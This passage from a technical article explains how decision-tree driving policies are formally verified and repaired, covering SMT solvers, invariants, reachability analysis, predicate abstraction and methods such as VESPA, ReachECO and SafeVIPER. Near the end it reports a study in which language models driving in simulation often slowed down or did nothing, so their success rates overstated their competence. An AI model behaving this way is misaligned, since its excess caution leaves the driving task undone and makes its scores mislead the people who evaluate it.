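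4. Ask participants to make a specific change, such as keeping a longer gap at high speed. Then use the solver to check the edited tree and simulations to see whether its behaviour has changed anywhere else.

The team should set the pass marks before the test and report each result separately. For example, suppose participants explain 19 of 20 decisions correctly but find only 6 of 20 planted faults. The tree is then useful for investigating accidents, but a human review would probably miss most faults. If engineers prune the tree or change its features, they need to repeat the test with new participants, because the original ones may remember the old tree.

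## Proving that the tree is safe

A solver can check whole runs of decisions, which a person reading the tree cannot do. Engineers give the solver one logical formula that combines the tree, the environment model and the specification, and that is true exactly when a permitted run ends in a collision.

### From a tree to a formula

A smaller tree than the earlier car-following one is enough to show each step. It uses only the gap to the car ahead, x, in metres, and the closing speed, r, in m/s:

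```
gap at most 40 m?
├─ yes: closing speed above 0?
│       ├─ yes → brake
│       └─ no  → hold speed
└─ no  → hold speed
```

Each path from the top to a leaf becomes a conjunction, a list of conditions joined by "and" (∧). This tree has three leaves, so it becomes three conjunctions joined by "or" (∨):

(x ≤ 40 ∧ r > 0 ∧ action = brake)
∨ (x ≤ 40 ∧ r ≤ 0 ∧ action = hold)
∨ (x > 40 ∧ action = hold)

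The environment model describes how one second of driving changes the state. The car ahead keeps a constant speed. The gap falls by the closing speed, and braking then lowers the closing speed by 4 m/s. With x′ and r′ for the values one second later, the model is:

x′ = x − r
action = brake → r′ = r − 4
action = hold → r′ = r

The tree and the model together form a formula Step(s, s′), which is true when the car moves from state s to state s′ in one second. The specification adds the start states, with a gap of 60 to 100 m and a closing speed of 0 to 10 m/s, and the unsafe states, with a gap of zero or less. To cover T seconds, a program copies Step T times, with new variables for each second:

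Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(s_T−1, s_T) ∧ (x₁ ≤ 0 ∨ … ∨ x_T ≤ 0)

Computer scientists call this technique bounded model checking. Bastani and colleagues use the same structure but merge the tree and the model into one function that is linear within each region of the state space. (Their paper joins the regions' equations with "or". They need "and", because each equation applies only if the state lies in its region, and is otherwise automatically true.)

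An SMT solver repeatedly chooses a leaf for each second and uses arithmetic to check whether the resulting inequalities have a common solution. If they do not, it identifies which ones conflict and rules out every combination that contains the conflict. For example, a car whose gap is not closing cannot be braking one second later, so the solver discards all runs with that pair of leaves at that point. Ruling out many sequences at once matters because three leaves and 20 seconds allow about 3.5 billion of them.

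### A proof and a counterexample

With closing speeds of at most 10 m/s, the formula has no solution, so the tree never causes a collision in this model. This case is small enough to check by hand. Until the tree brakes, the gap shrinks by at most 10 m per second, so it is still above 30 m when braking begins. At the highest closing speed, the gap then shrinks by 10, 6 and 2 m before the cars start to move apart, which leaves more than 12 m, and slower approaches leave more. Engineers can also use the solver to prove this margin by replacing x ≤ 0 with x ≤ 12 in the formula.

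If the initial closing speed can reach 14 m/s, the formula has solutions. The solver returns one as a complete run, such as the following:

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 68.5 m | 14 m/s | hold |
| 1 s | 54.5 m | 14 m/s | hold |
| 2 s | 40.5 m | 14 m/s | hold |
| 3 s | 26.5 m | 14 m/s | brake |
| 4 s | 12.5 m | 10 m/s | brake |
| 5 s | 2.5 m | 6 m/s | brake |
| 6 s | −3.5 m | 2 m/s | collision |

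The mistake happens after two seconds, when the tree doesn't brake because the gap is half a metre too long. Braking then would have left 8.5 m. A few simulated runs could easily miss this fault. At 14 m/s, cars that start 65, 80 or 95 m behind all stop closing in time, although 40% of the permitted start gaps lead to a collision. By repeating the check with different limits, engineers would find that the tree is safe up to a closing speed of 12.8 m/s.

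Raising the threshold from 40 to 60 m fixes the tree. At 14 m/s, braking now begins at a gap of more than 46 m. The gap then shrinks by 32 m, so more than 14 m remain.

### What happens if the car ahead brakes

The proof for 10 m/s assumes that the car ahead never slows down. Suppose it brakes at 8 m/s² for one second, starting when the tree with the 40 m threshold first brakes. The car behind loses 4 m/s in that second and the car ahead loses 8 m/s, so the closing speed rises from 10 to 14 m/s. From the start of braking, the gap would have to shrink by 10, 14, 10, 6 and 2 m, a total of 42 m, before the cars stopped closing. The tree starts braking at a gap of 40 m or less, so every approach at 10 m/s ends in a collision, whatever the initial gap.

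The original proof remains correct under its traffic assumptions. To cover braking by the car ahead as well, engineers introduce a variable b, between 0 and 8, for each second and add it to the new closing speed. The solver can set each b to any value in that range, so a proof covers every way the car might brake within those limits.

This freedom also reveals faults that a single test scenario would miss. With the 60 m threshold, the scenario above leaves a gap of more than 8 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s. But the solver can make the car ahead brake earlier. If the follower starts 88.5 m behind and the car ahead brakes in the first second, the closing speed is 18 m/s from then on. Two seconds later the gap is 60.5 m, which is just above the threshold, so the tree does not brake and the cars collide.

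The model also has to limit how long the car ahead can brake. Otherwise the solver could consider cases where that car keeps braking after it has stopped and starts to drive backwards. Engineers can prevent this by adding the speed of the car ahead as a third state variable that cannot fall below zero. This makes the model more realistic, but it also makes the formula larger and the proof harder.

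### How long the guarantee lasts

Unrolling the formula for T seconds gives a bounded proof, which can miss all the interesting behaviour for some starts. A car that starts 100 m behind and closes at 1 m/s needs a minute to reach the braking threshold, so a 20-second proof does not show what happens then. Two other methods can cover unlimited time.

| Method | Time covered | Meaning of a reported violation |
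|---|---|---|
| Bounded proof by unrolling | the chosen number of steps | a real run of the model |
| Inductive invariant | unlimited | the invariant is unsuitable, or the policy is unsafe |
| Reachability analysis | the steps computed, or unlimited if no new states appear | a real run or a false alarm |

An inductive invariant replaces the long formula with a check of a single step. For the original tree, with closing speeds of at most 10 m/s, the following three conditions work:

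r ≤ 10, x ≥ 5 and x ≥ 5 + 2.5·r

All start states meet these conditions, because they never require a gap of more than 30 m. No collision state does, because the gap is at least 5 m. To confirm that no single step breaks the conditions, the solver treats each leaf as a separate case:

- If the tree brakes, the gap shrinks by r. The distance 5 + 2.5·r shrinks by 10 m, because r falls by 4. Since r is at most 10, the gap remains long enough, and it also stays above 5 m.
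- If the gap is above 40 m, it is still above 30 m one second later, which is enough for any permitted closing speed.
- If the gap is not closing, it cannot become too short.

The tree is therefore safe for any length of time, including during the slow approach that the 20-second proof did not cover. The guaranteed margin is only 5 m, although the true margin is more than 12 m.

The hard part is finding a suitable invariant. The conditions "gap above 12 m and closing speed at most 10 m/s" hold in every state the car can reach, but they fail the single-step check. A car that is 13 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s meets both conditions, but one second later the gap is 3 m. The car never reaches that starting state in a real run, but the solver checks every state that meets the conditions. Engineers then have to add a condition that excludes such states, like the one above that links the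 gap to the closing speed.

Reachability analysis works forward from the start states instead. A program represents the states as one or more sets, such as boxes, and calculates where each set can be one second later. If a box crosses a threshold in the tree, the program splits the box there and applies the matching action to each part. It then checks whether any of the resulting boxes overlap the unsafe states. If a step produces only states that earlier sets already contain, later steps can't reach new ones, so the check covers unlimited time.

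The exact set of reachable states is often too complicated to store, so the program uses a larger, simpler set that contains it, called an over-approximation. This can cause false alarms. With the original tree, for example, a false alarm occurs if the program saves memory by merging all boxes into one after each step. After the first second of braking, the braking cars have gaps above 20 m and closing speeds up to 6 m/s, while those still holding speed have gaps above 30 m and closing speeds up to 10 m/s. The merged box contains all gaps above 20 m with all closing speeds up to 10 m/s, including a car 21 m behind that closes at 10 m/s, which no run produces. Three seconds later, the box includes collisions.

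Over-approximation cannot cause a false proof of safety. The larger set contains every state that the model can reach, so if it contains no collision, the model cannot reach one. König and colleagues, whose verifier for longer runs also propagates boxes, therefore treat every "safe" verdict as a proof but note that an "unsafe" verdict may be wrong.

Unrolling and reachability analysis can also be combined. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) divides a long run into short blocks, unrolls the formula within each block and passes a set of reachable states to the next. Each formula contains only a few copies of the policy, which often makes it much easier to solve. However, errors accumulate from block to block, so the sets may become too large to be useful.

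### What VIPER's authors proved

Bastani and colleagues used the SMT solver Z3 for their proofs. For the simplified Pong game, they wanted to show that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. The state consists of five numbers that give the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. They combined a bounded proof with an invariant by showing that a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to travel down and back. Each return is another permitted start, so the argument repeats indefinitely.

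The first attempt failed because of the oscillating paddle described in the first section. Examining the counterexample by hand led to two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the original choice was clearly bad. The other made the paddle one unit longer, which changes the game rather than the policy. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and every check took less than five seconds.

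The ten-step proof for cart-pole from the first section is considerably weaker. It covers only runs that start with all four state variables within 0.05 of zero, and ten steps last a fifth of a second at the task's usual rate of 50 decisions per second. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to complete the proof.

The linear approximation of the physics is another weakness because, unlike an over-approximation, it may not contain the true behaviour. The real pole could therefore fall even though the model's pole does not. Bastani and colleagues argue that the approximation is good while the pole is nearly upright, and suggest upper and lower linear bounds on the equations as a more rigorous alternative. SafeVIPER's driving proof also uses a linearised model, so the same concern applies.

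They also proved that the cart-pole tree with linear leaves, described earlier, brings the pole to rest. Such a proof needs a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal, positive in every other state, and falls continuously until the system reaches the goal. The energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl with friction falls in a similar way. An optimisation program found a suitable function in 3.9 seconds. The proof covers every starting state in which all variables are within 0.03 of zero, but it again uses an approximation of the equations. A method that checks small regions one at a time ran for more than ten minutes and covered only 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume.

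No equations describing the original Atari Pong were available, so the tree could not be proved to win. Its robustness was checked instead, meaning how far a state can change before the tree chooses a different action. A program calculates the smallest change that would move the state into each leaf with a different action, and the smallest of these values is the tree's robustness at that state. In the car-following tree, a car 43 m behind and closing at 5 m/s is 3 m from the braking threshold, so an error of less than 3 m in the measured distance cannot change the tree's action.

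The same checks took much longer on a neural network, as the first section described, and calculated the distance only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. Robustness is useful when sensors are inaccurate, but it does not show that the action is right, because a tree that always accelerates is also perfectly robust.

### Collisions between two decisions

All the proofs so far check the state only at fixed moments. Suppose the car-following model spread each second's braking evenly over that second, as a real car does. If a car closes at 2 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², the gap is half a metre shorter after half a second and back to its original length after one second. If the gap is 0.4 m at both moments the solver checks, the cars have collided in between.

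Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, presented the first algorithm that checks the entire motion of a system controlled by a tree. For each period between decisions, it works as follows:

1. The program passes a set of states down the tree. At each test, it checks whether all states take the same branch and splits the set if they do not.
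2. For each resulting set, it calculates the motion under the leaf's action, using the differential equations of the system.
3. It produces one set that contains every state during the period and another that contains every state at the end.
4. It checks the first set for violations and passes the second to the tree for the next decision.

The sets are Taylor models, each made up of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the error. They can follow curved motion much more closely than boxes. However, when a set crosses a threshold, the program replaces each part with a box that encloses it. This adds states that the system cannot reach, and they accumulate, especially if the action changes often. Starting from several smaller sets can help, because each one is less likely to cross a threshold.

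The largest test involved a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, which had to follow a path without leaving a safety corridor. The tree had 177 nodes and imitated a neural network. Running on a laptop, the program proved that the tree kept the quadrotor safe for all 30 control periods from every permitted start. The paper gives the time as 84 seconds in a table and 6.5 minutes in the text. Both are faster than an earlier proof for the network, which required 16 separate sets of starting states and took 10 to 59 minutes for each.

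The other trees were much smaller. Schilling and colleagues proved that a five-node tree for cart-pole is safe forever, because the program eventually found no new combinations of the pole's angle and angular speed. The tree uses only these two values to make decisions, so the cart's position and speed did not matter. They also proved that a nine-node tree drives a car out of a valley within 132 steps. König and colleagues point out that earlier proofs for this task covered only 15% to 30% of the normal start positions.

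A general-purpose reachability tool stopped making progress on these problems as soon as it had to split a set. On cart-pole, it completed only 4 of 25 control periods, which took 22 seconds. The new program was faster mainly because it used the structure of the tree. It considered only branches that the current states could reach, and it did not split a set if all the relevant leaves had the same action. In a preliminary test, however, it could not verify a cart-pole policy that starts with the pole hanging down.

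### Grouping states by their properties

Predicate abstraction reduces a large or infinite set of states to a small number of groups. A predicate is a condition that is true or false in each state, such as "the gap is at most 40 m". States that match on every predicate form one abstract state. A program connects one abstract state to another if the policy leads from at least one real state in the first to a real state in the second. If no path connects the start to a collision, the policy is safe for unlimited time.

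Suppose the predicates for the original car-following tree are "gap at most 40 m", "gap at most 0" and "closing speed above 0". The program finds a path to a collision, because the group of braking cars includes one that is 5 m behind and closing at 10 m/s. No run reaches that state from a permitted start, so the path is spurious. The program checks whether a real run follows the path and, if not, adds predicates that rule it out. The three conditions of the invariant above would be enough here. This cycle is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

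*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to policies made of several trees. Each tree gives every action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. These ensembles often imitate a network better than a single tree of the same depth, but to verify them, a solver has to consider combinations of leaves from different trees.

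They used Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles. It accepts only separate limits on each variable, such as 60 ≤ x ≤ 100, but an environment model also needs equations such as x′ = x − r. They converted each equation into additional trees to get around this. If a state violates the equation, these trees subtract so much from the score of the action in question that the policy cannot choose it. Veritas can then solve the original problem using only limits on individual variables. The number of additional trees can grow exponentially with the number of variables in an equation, but the equations in these tasks were short.

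The experiments covered planning tasks, such as stacking blocks and moving aircraft parts to a factory, and a small robot that had to avoid obstacles. The ensembles had up to 30 trees with up to 15 levels. Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 and the optimisation program Gurobi in all but the smallest tasks. The program proved some ensembles safe within seconds, but could not determine within 12 hours whether the networks they imitated were safe. Most ensembles performed about as well as their networks, although good ones were sometimes hard to train for the aircraft-parts task.

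The robot task is the closest of these to driving. The robot measures distances with a laser sensor and can turn left, turn right or move forward. The exact equations for the sensor readings are nonlinear, so Jain and colleagues replaced them with a range of readings that includes the true ones. One of the two networks they used could drive the robot into a wall, but both ensembles copied from it were provably safe because they turned away at the last step. The researchers call this a coincidence. It shows why a proof about a tree does not apply to the network it imitates.

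A newer method, from *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026), is faster on many of the planning tasks. It stores large sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact networks of yes-or-no tests on the individual bits of each variable. The table compares both methods on the block-stacking task, with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

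| Blocks | Ensemble | Predicate abstraction | Symbolic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 trees, depth 4 | 7 s | 3 s |
| 6 | 20 trees, depth 8 | 3,153 s | 138 s |
| 8 | 30 trees, depth 8 | 12,140 s | 1,459 s |
| 8 | 20 trees, depth 8 | no verdict | no verdict |

With 20 trees of depth 8, the check took about two minutes for six blocks, but neither method could finish it for eight. The eight-block policy with 30 trees was easier to check despite its size, perhaps because it does not use action costs as inputs. For the unsolved policy, symbolic search still gave a bounded proof that no unsafe run has 28 steps or fewer.

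Symbolic search requires whole-number variables within fixed limits. To use it for driving, engineers would have to round gaps and speeds in a way that cannot hide a collision. Predicate abstraction also works with continuous values. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extended it to models with probabilities in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, though for neural policies rather than trees.

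### What makes a proof hard

The most obvious difficulty is the number of time steps. If a set can split between all leaves at every decision, each decision multiplies the number of sets by the number of leaves. The quadrotor tree has 89 leaves, so 30 decisions could produce about 3 × 10⁵⁸ sets. The proof still took only minutes, because the reachable states usually stayed on one side of each threshold. According to Schilling and colleagues, computing time depends more on how often a set crosses a threshold than on the size of the tree. A small tree that constantly switches between braking and accelerating can therefore be harder to verify than a large one that rarely changes its action.

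They also proved that no algorithm can decide for every tree whether it is safe for unlimited time, even if each action only adds fixed amounts to the state variables. Such a tree can simulate any computer program, using the state variables as memory. Deciding whether the tree ever reaches an unsafe state is therefore as hard as deciding whether the program ever stops, which is impossible in general. Some trees can still be proved safe, as cart-pole shows. An algorithm can always decide whether a tree is safe for a fixed number of steps, but every known one takes exponential time in the worst case.

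Additional state features make the sets harder to represent. Dividing each feature into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for the car-following example, but 10³⁸ for the highway policy with 19 inputs described in the previous section. Solvers avoid checking every cell, but they must still track relationships between features. A box bounds each feature separately, so it can't represent, for example, the fact that only cars with a long gap are closing quickly. König and colleagues' method can instead use zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with sloping sides. These preserve such relationships during linear motion but fit less exactly after a split.

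Nonlinear equations are another problem. The car-following model is linear because each decision lasts exactly one second, but steering introduces sines and cosines, and stopping distances depend on the square of the speed. A solver for linear arithmetic cannot handle these directly, so engineers have to enclose the curves between straight lines. Tighter enclosures cause fewer false alarms but need more pieces, which gives the solver more cases to check.

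Other cars combine all these difficulties. Each car adds at least a position and a speed to the model, which also has to allow for the driver's choices. If six surrounding cars can each brake, hold speed or accelerate every second, there are 729 combinations after one second and about 4 × 10²⁸ after ten. A lane change can also replace the "nearest car ahead" with a different vehicle, making the gap jump from, say, 60 m to 15 m. The solver has to check every moment at which this could happen.

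## Repairing a tree that fails the proof

A check can fail even when the policy is safe, because the verifier may raise a false alarm or the specification may require something impossible. Engineers therefore need to find the cause before they change anything.

### Telling a real failure from a false alarm

An SMT solver returns a specific run, which engineers can replay, but a violation found by reachability analysis may be a false alarm. Four checks help to find the cause:

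1. Simulate the policy in the environment model from many of the start states that led to the violation. A single collision proves that the failure is real.
2. If no run collides, split these start states into smaller groups and verify each one separately. Smaller sets usually bring in fewer unreachable states. If every group passes, the alarm was false.
3. If the failure is real, work out whether any sequence of actions would have prevented it. If not, the specification includes an impossible start.
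4. Replay the run in a more detailed simulator. If the car does not collide there, the environment model may be too pessimistic.

König and colleagues used the first two checks to test their own verifier. One task was mountain car, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. They ran 1,024 simulations from each of 2,737 groups of start states that had no proof, and 98.6% of the groups contained a real failure.

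False alarms were more common on cart-pole. The researchers split the start states behind the first violation into 16 parts. In 16 of 21 cases, every part passed the step where the original check had failed, so the alarm was false. A real failure could still occur later. A single step typically enlarged a set by no more than 0.02% in any dimension, but these errors accumulate when enlarged sets cross thresholds in the tree.

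Sometimes it is unclear whether a failure found during verification could actually happen. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to steer a simulated car past two obstacles. It had no collisions in 1,000 test runs, but reachability analysis found a possible collision after three steps. They obtained a proof by changing the steering in 39 small regions of the state space. The test runs almost never entered some of these regions, so the failures there may have been rare or impossible in practice. When such a small change is enough for a proof, engineers can make it without knowing whether the failures were real.

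### Choosing a response

| Response | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the tree | the fault is easy to locate | the edit causes a failure elsewhere |
| Change the specification or model | it includes impossible starts or unrealistic traffic | the proof covers fewer real situations |
| Retrain from scratch | the reward conflicts with the specification | the new tree fails too |
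| Retrain from the failing states | a good policy fails in rare situations | the tree gets worse at its ordinary task |

Raising the car-following tree's threshold from 40 to 60 m was an edit to the tree. Engineers could instead have lowered the highest closing speed in the specification to 12.8 m/s. The original tree would then have passed, but it would still crash at 14 m/s. Narrowing a specification like this is acceptable only if something else ensures that the excluded situation never occurs. The longer paddle that Bastani and colleagues used in their simplified Pong game was a similar change, because it made the task easier.

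Retraining from scratch with the same reward may not produce a tree that passes the proof. König and colleagues extracted 21 cart-pole trees with VIPER and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps.

### Changing individual actions

An edit has to change the decision that caused the collision, which may come several steps before it. In the earlier car-following counterexample, the mistake came four seconds before the collision. The car was already braking during the last three seconds, so changing its actions then would not have helped.

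ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, searches for such decisions automatically:

1. The program propagates sets of states until one of them reaches an unsafe state.
2. It tries other actions in the step before the violation. If none of them works, it goes back another step and looks for a longer sequence of safe actions.
3. Two failures may require different actions in the same region of the state space. A solver therefore looks for one choice of actions that prevents all the failures found so far and stays close to the original policy.
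4. The program applies the changes and resumes verification from the earliest step they affect.

The researchers proved that, under stated assumptions, this procedure always ends, either with a provably safe policy or with the verdict "unknown".

In tests on adaptive cruise control, where a car follows another that drives at a constant speed, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers, with proofs that cover unlimited time, and raised their average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. When ReachECO was given the states that make a collision unavoidable, repair and verification took about two seconds and changed 8% of the regions. Retraining the same type of controller on the failing regions also led to proofs, but it took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the regions. Without the information about unavoidable collisions, ReachECO took about 19 seconds. A different retraining method that also lacked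 this information did not eliminate collisions even in simulation.

These controllers are logic circuits rather than trees, but they also divide the state space into boxes with one action each, so the idea should also work for trees. Changing one box in a tree may require up to two new tests for each feature, so many small repairs could make the tree much harder to read.

### Retraining from the failing states

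VESPA, the method of König and colleagues, repairs a tree through further training. The researchers applied it to trees that SYMPOL had trained directly. It repeats four steps:

1. The program runs a reachability analysis with boxes or zonotopes until one of these sets overlaps the unsafe states. To save memory, it drops any set that lies inside another with the same action.
2. It takes the unsafe part of each violating set and traces it back by reversing the recorded actions one at a time.
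3. It trains the tree further with PPO. Half the training episodes start in the regions it has found. The other half start from ordinary states, so that the tree does not forget what it already does well.
4. It verifies the new tree and keeps it only if the result meets a set standard. On cart-pole, the new proof must cover at least as many steps as the old one. Otherwise the program discards the new tree and trains the old one again with different random numbers.

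How far back the program goes matters. In the car-following counterexample, a training episode that started three seconds before the collision would be useless, because by then it is too late to brake. König and colleagues compared several distances for cart-pole and chose ten steps. For mountain car, they went back all 200 steps because the first few actions strongly affect whether the car reaches the top.

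Each region is equally likely to provide a start state, regardless of its size. This matters because ordinary training rarely encounters unusual failures. One round of training has 100,000 steps, enough for 500 cart-pole episodes of 200 steps. If 12 in 100 million start states lead to failure, ordinary training would start from one of them about once in 17,000 rounds.

To measure the benefit of the counterexamples, the researchers also ran the same loop with ordinary start states only.

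| | Cart-pole | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof must show | no failure for 200 steps | the car reaches the goal within 200 steps |
| Runs per method | 48 | 60 |
| Before repair | 63.8 steps proved on average | 55.7% of start regions proved on average |
| After repair with counterexamples | at least 92.7 steps | 53 runs with a full proof |
| After repair without counterexamples | at least 85.2 steps | 46 runs with a full proof |
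| Average return before repair | 496 | 84 |
| Average return after repair, with and without counterexamples | 423 and 477 | 92 and 92 |

Counterexamples made the repair faster. On cart-pole, the trees averaged 85.1 proved steps after two rounds with counterexamples, and took ten rounds to get that far without them. But the loop without counterexamples still eventually gained about 21 steps, compared with 29 for the full method, so much of the improvement came from training longer and keeping only trees whose proofs did not get shorter. The true difference may be larger, because the verifier ran out of memory more often with counterexamples (40 of 48 runs) than without (26 of 48).

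No cart-pole run produced a proof for all 200 steps, and 92.7 steps cover less than two seconds. The longer proofs also came with a lower return. The median return after repair was 492, so most trees lost little and a few became much worse. König and colleagues suggest that the return fell because training episodes stopped at step 200, while the return is measured over up to 500 steps.

The mountain-car result is much better, but it proves that the car reaches a goal, not that it avoids a danger. Neither task includes other drivers. VESPA assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, so engineers would have to extend it before using it in traffic.

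For a tree extracted with VIPER, engineers could let the oracle drive from the traced-back states and add its actions to the training data. This would help only if the oracle handles those states correctly. König and colleagues did not test this repair.

### What good test scores missed

As the first section described, König and colleagues could not prove six cart-pole trees safe for 200 steps, although all six had near-maximal scores. Three came from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, and both trees with confirmed failures came from VIPER. Testing would need about 25 million runs for a 95% chance of finding a failure in the one that failed less often.

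The researchers also sampled 100 million start states for each of the other VIPER trees, including those with low scores. They found failures within 200 steps in 20 of the 21.

The other four high-scoring trees had no confirmed failures and may be safe.

### Building a program and its proof together

Instead of repairing a finished policy, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, construct a policy and its proof at the same time. Their technique is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A person first provides a sketch, which is a formula with missing numbers, such as action = θ₁·x + θ₂·y. The software then works as follows:

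1. It picks a start state that no proof covers yet.
2. It searches for values of θ₁ and θ₂ that make the formula act like the neural oracle in simulation while avoiding unsafe states.
3. It looks for an inductive invariant that proves the formula safe. If it finds none, it shrinks the region of start states around the chosen one and tries again.
4. It stores the formula and its invariant. An SMT solver then searches for a start state outside all the stored invariants. If there is one, the process repeats from that state.

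In this method, a counterexample is a start state without a proof, and that state does not necessarily lead to a failure. The finished program is a list of rules. It uses the first formula if the state lies in the first invariant, the second formula if the state lies only in the second, and so on.

For an oscillating system with two variables, x and y, the two formulas 0.39x − 1.41y and 0.88x − 2.34y were enough. Neither had a proof for every start state, but together their proofs covered all of them. The formulas are easy to read, but the condition for using the first is a polynomial with a dozen terms, which is much harder to follow than a test like "gap below 15 m?".

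The program can also act as a fallback while the neural network drives. Before each of the network's actions, the software predicts the next state. It allows the action if that state is within the invariant, and otherwise uses the program's action, which is provably safe in the model. Engineers therefore do not have to repair the network.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on four driving-related tasks. In the self-driving task, a car had to avoid canals on both sides of the road. In lane keeping, it had to stay between the markings on a road that might curve. In the other two, platoons of four and eight cars had to keep safe distances. The last two columns show how many steps the system took to settle into a steady state.

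| Task | Network failures in 1,000 runs | Time to build the program | Fallback actions in 1,000 runs | Steps, network with fallback | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving | 61 | 185 s | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 183 s | 64 | 375 | 644 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 609 s | 8 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,217 s | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |

The fallback prevented the failures in all four tasks. The program alone was also safe but slower, taking 3.5 times as many steps in the self-driving task.

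The method can also adapt a system to a changed environment. The researchers added an obstacle to the self-driving task and used a larger network that had been trained without it. On its own, this network failed in 203 of 1,000 runs. Building a new fallback took 392 seconds, whereas training a network of that size took at least 1,500. However, the car relied heavily on the fallback, which had to act about 108 times per run.

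The user also has to choose how complex the invariant may be. In the self-driving task, the software found no suitable polynomial of degree 2 within two hours but found one of degree 4 in 24 seconds. With eight cars, a search at degree 8 ran out of time. The procedure may never finish, because it can keep shrinking the region of start states. All four tasks concern steering or spacing, so they do not show whether the method works for choosing manoeuvres such as overtaking.

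### Which steps software can do

No method described so far automates the whole pipeline. The table shows how software and people typically divide the work.

| Step | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Choose features and actions | little | decides what the policy can observe and do |
| Write the specification | drafts rules from recordings or legal texts | sets the limits and approves the rules |
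| Build the environment model | little | chooses the equations and what other drivers may do |
| Design the reward | adjusts the weight of a safety cost | decides what to reward and penalise |
| Train the oracle | runs the training | looks for tricks and excessive caution |
| Extract the tree | collects examples and fits trees | chooses the size and form of the tree |
| Translate the tree into a formula | does all of it | – |
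| Verify | searches for a proof or a violation | chooses the method and may supply an invariant |
| Diagnose a failure | replays runs and splits sets | judges whether the model or specification is wrong |
| Repair | edits or retrains the policy | corrects the model or specification |

Software automates most of the work from training to the first verification result, and VESPA and ReachECO extend this automation to repairing the policy. People still define the unsafe states and the behaviour of traffic, which determine what the proof means. If either definition is wrong, an automatic repair loop cannot correct it and will produce a policy that satisfies the wrong specification.

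### Policies and invariants written by language models

Language models can do some of the remaining work. *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to write a driving policy without training an oracle. The model first describes tactics in words, such as changing lane if the car ahead is too close and the gap is closing quickly, or slowing down instead if the next lane is not safe. It then turns the tactics into a Python function that works as a decision tree. After a simulated collision, it receives the recent paths of all the vehicles, identifies whether the tactic or the code was at fault, and suggests a correction.

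Zeng and colleagues report that the resulting policies drove better in the highway-env simulator than policies from reinforcement learning and other language-model methods. However, the corrections rely on simulated collisions, so the loop can miss rare failures, as ordinary testing can. If the function contains only simple comparisons, engineers could in principle translate it into a formula and verify it like any other tree.

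Success rates in such simulations can also be misleading. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) tested language models that chose each driving action themselves. Their success rates ranged from 72% to 94%, but the models often slowed down or did nothing. The model with the highest success rate never changed lanes, and the one that drove fastest had the lowest.

Language models can also propose invariants. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 mathematical control problems with up to eight variables, including 68 in which the model also had to design the controller. For each problem, the model looked for a barrier certificate, a function that is zero or negative at every start state, is positive at every unsafe state, and cannot become positive during a run. The software retrieved a similar solved problem, prompted the model for a proposal, and tested the proposal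 at 5,000 points. If it passed, an SMT solver checked it for all states. The model received any counterexamples and tried again.

With this procedure, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 of the 100 problems, compared with 41 from a single prompt. ChatGPT-4o solved 46, compared with 17. Both are older models, so current ones may do better. But some of the problems are easy. In one, each step moves the state to a hundredth of its previous distance from the origin, so a circle that separates the start states from the unsafe ones is enough to solve it.

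Language models are well suited to proposing invariants because the solver rejects wrong ones, so a mistake only wastes time. The solver takes the specification and environment model as given, however, so it would not catch an error in either. Kresse and colleagues disclose that they used generative AI tools to help derive the approximations of motion their proofs depend on. An error in these approximations could invalidate a proof without causing any check to fail, so at least one of the researchers independently verified the technical information from these tools.

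## What driving studies have built and proved

With SafeVIPER, Schmidt and colleagues applied VIPER's three stages to overtaking on a motorway. Plinge, Kontes and colleagues (2024) describe the method and its results in *Safe and Reliable AI for Autonomous Systems*, a chapter of the open-access book *Unlocking Artificial Intelligence*. They believe SafeVIPER was the first use of VIPER for automated driving that included a safety proof.

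Other driving studies leave out a stage or change the order. One makes the policy safe before compressing it into a tree, another trains the tree directly, and a third proves properties of a program that switches between neural networks.

### SafeVIPER's overtaking task

Three cars drive in a line in the right lane of a highway. The automated car is the fastest but starts at the back. The middle car is faster than the one in front of it, so it may pull out just as the automated car is about to pass. The policy has to choose whether to overtake both cars at once or wait until the middle car has finished overtaking.

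The other two cars follow standard traffic models. The intelligent driver model sets their acceleration, and MOBIL determines when they change lanes, so as to limit the braking this causes. Each run starts with random distances and speeds and lasts 40 time steps, or until a collision. The automated car can accelerate, brake, move left, move right or do nothing. Its score is its position along the road at the end of the run.

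Training makes the network keep a safe distance. The tree printed in the 2024 chapter comes from a network trained with PPO, so VIPER's usual weights were not directly available.

### The safety extensions

SafeVIPER extracts the tree as follows:

1. The current policy drives, and the program adds its experience to a general dataset.
2. If a run violates a safety constraint, the program also stores it in a separate set of critical runs.
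3. The program trains a new tree on all the critical runs and a sample of the general data.
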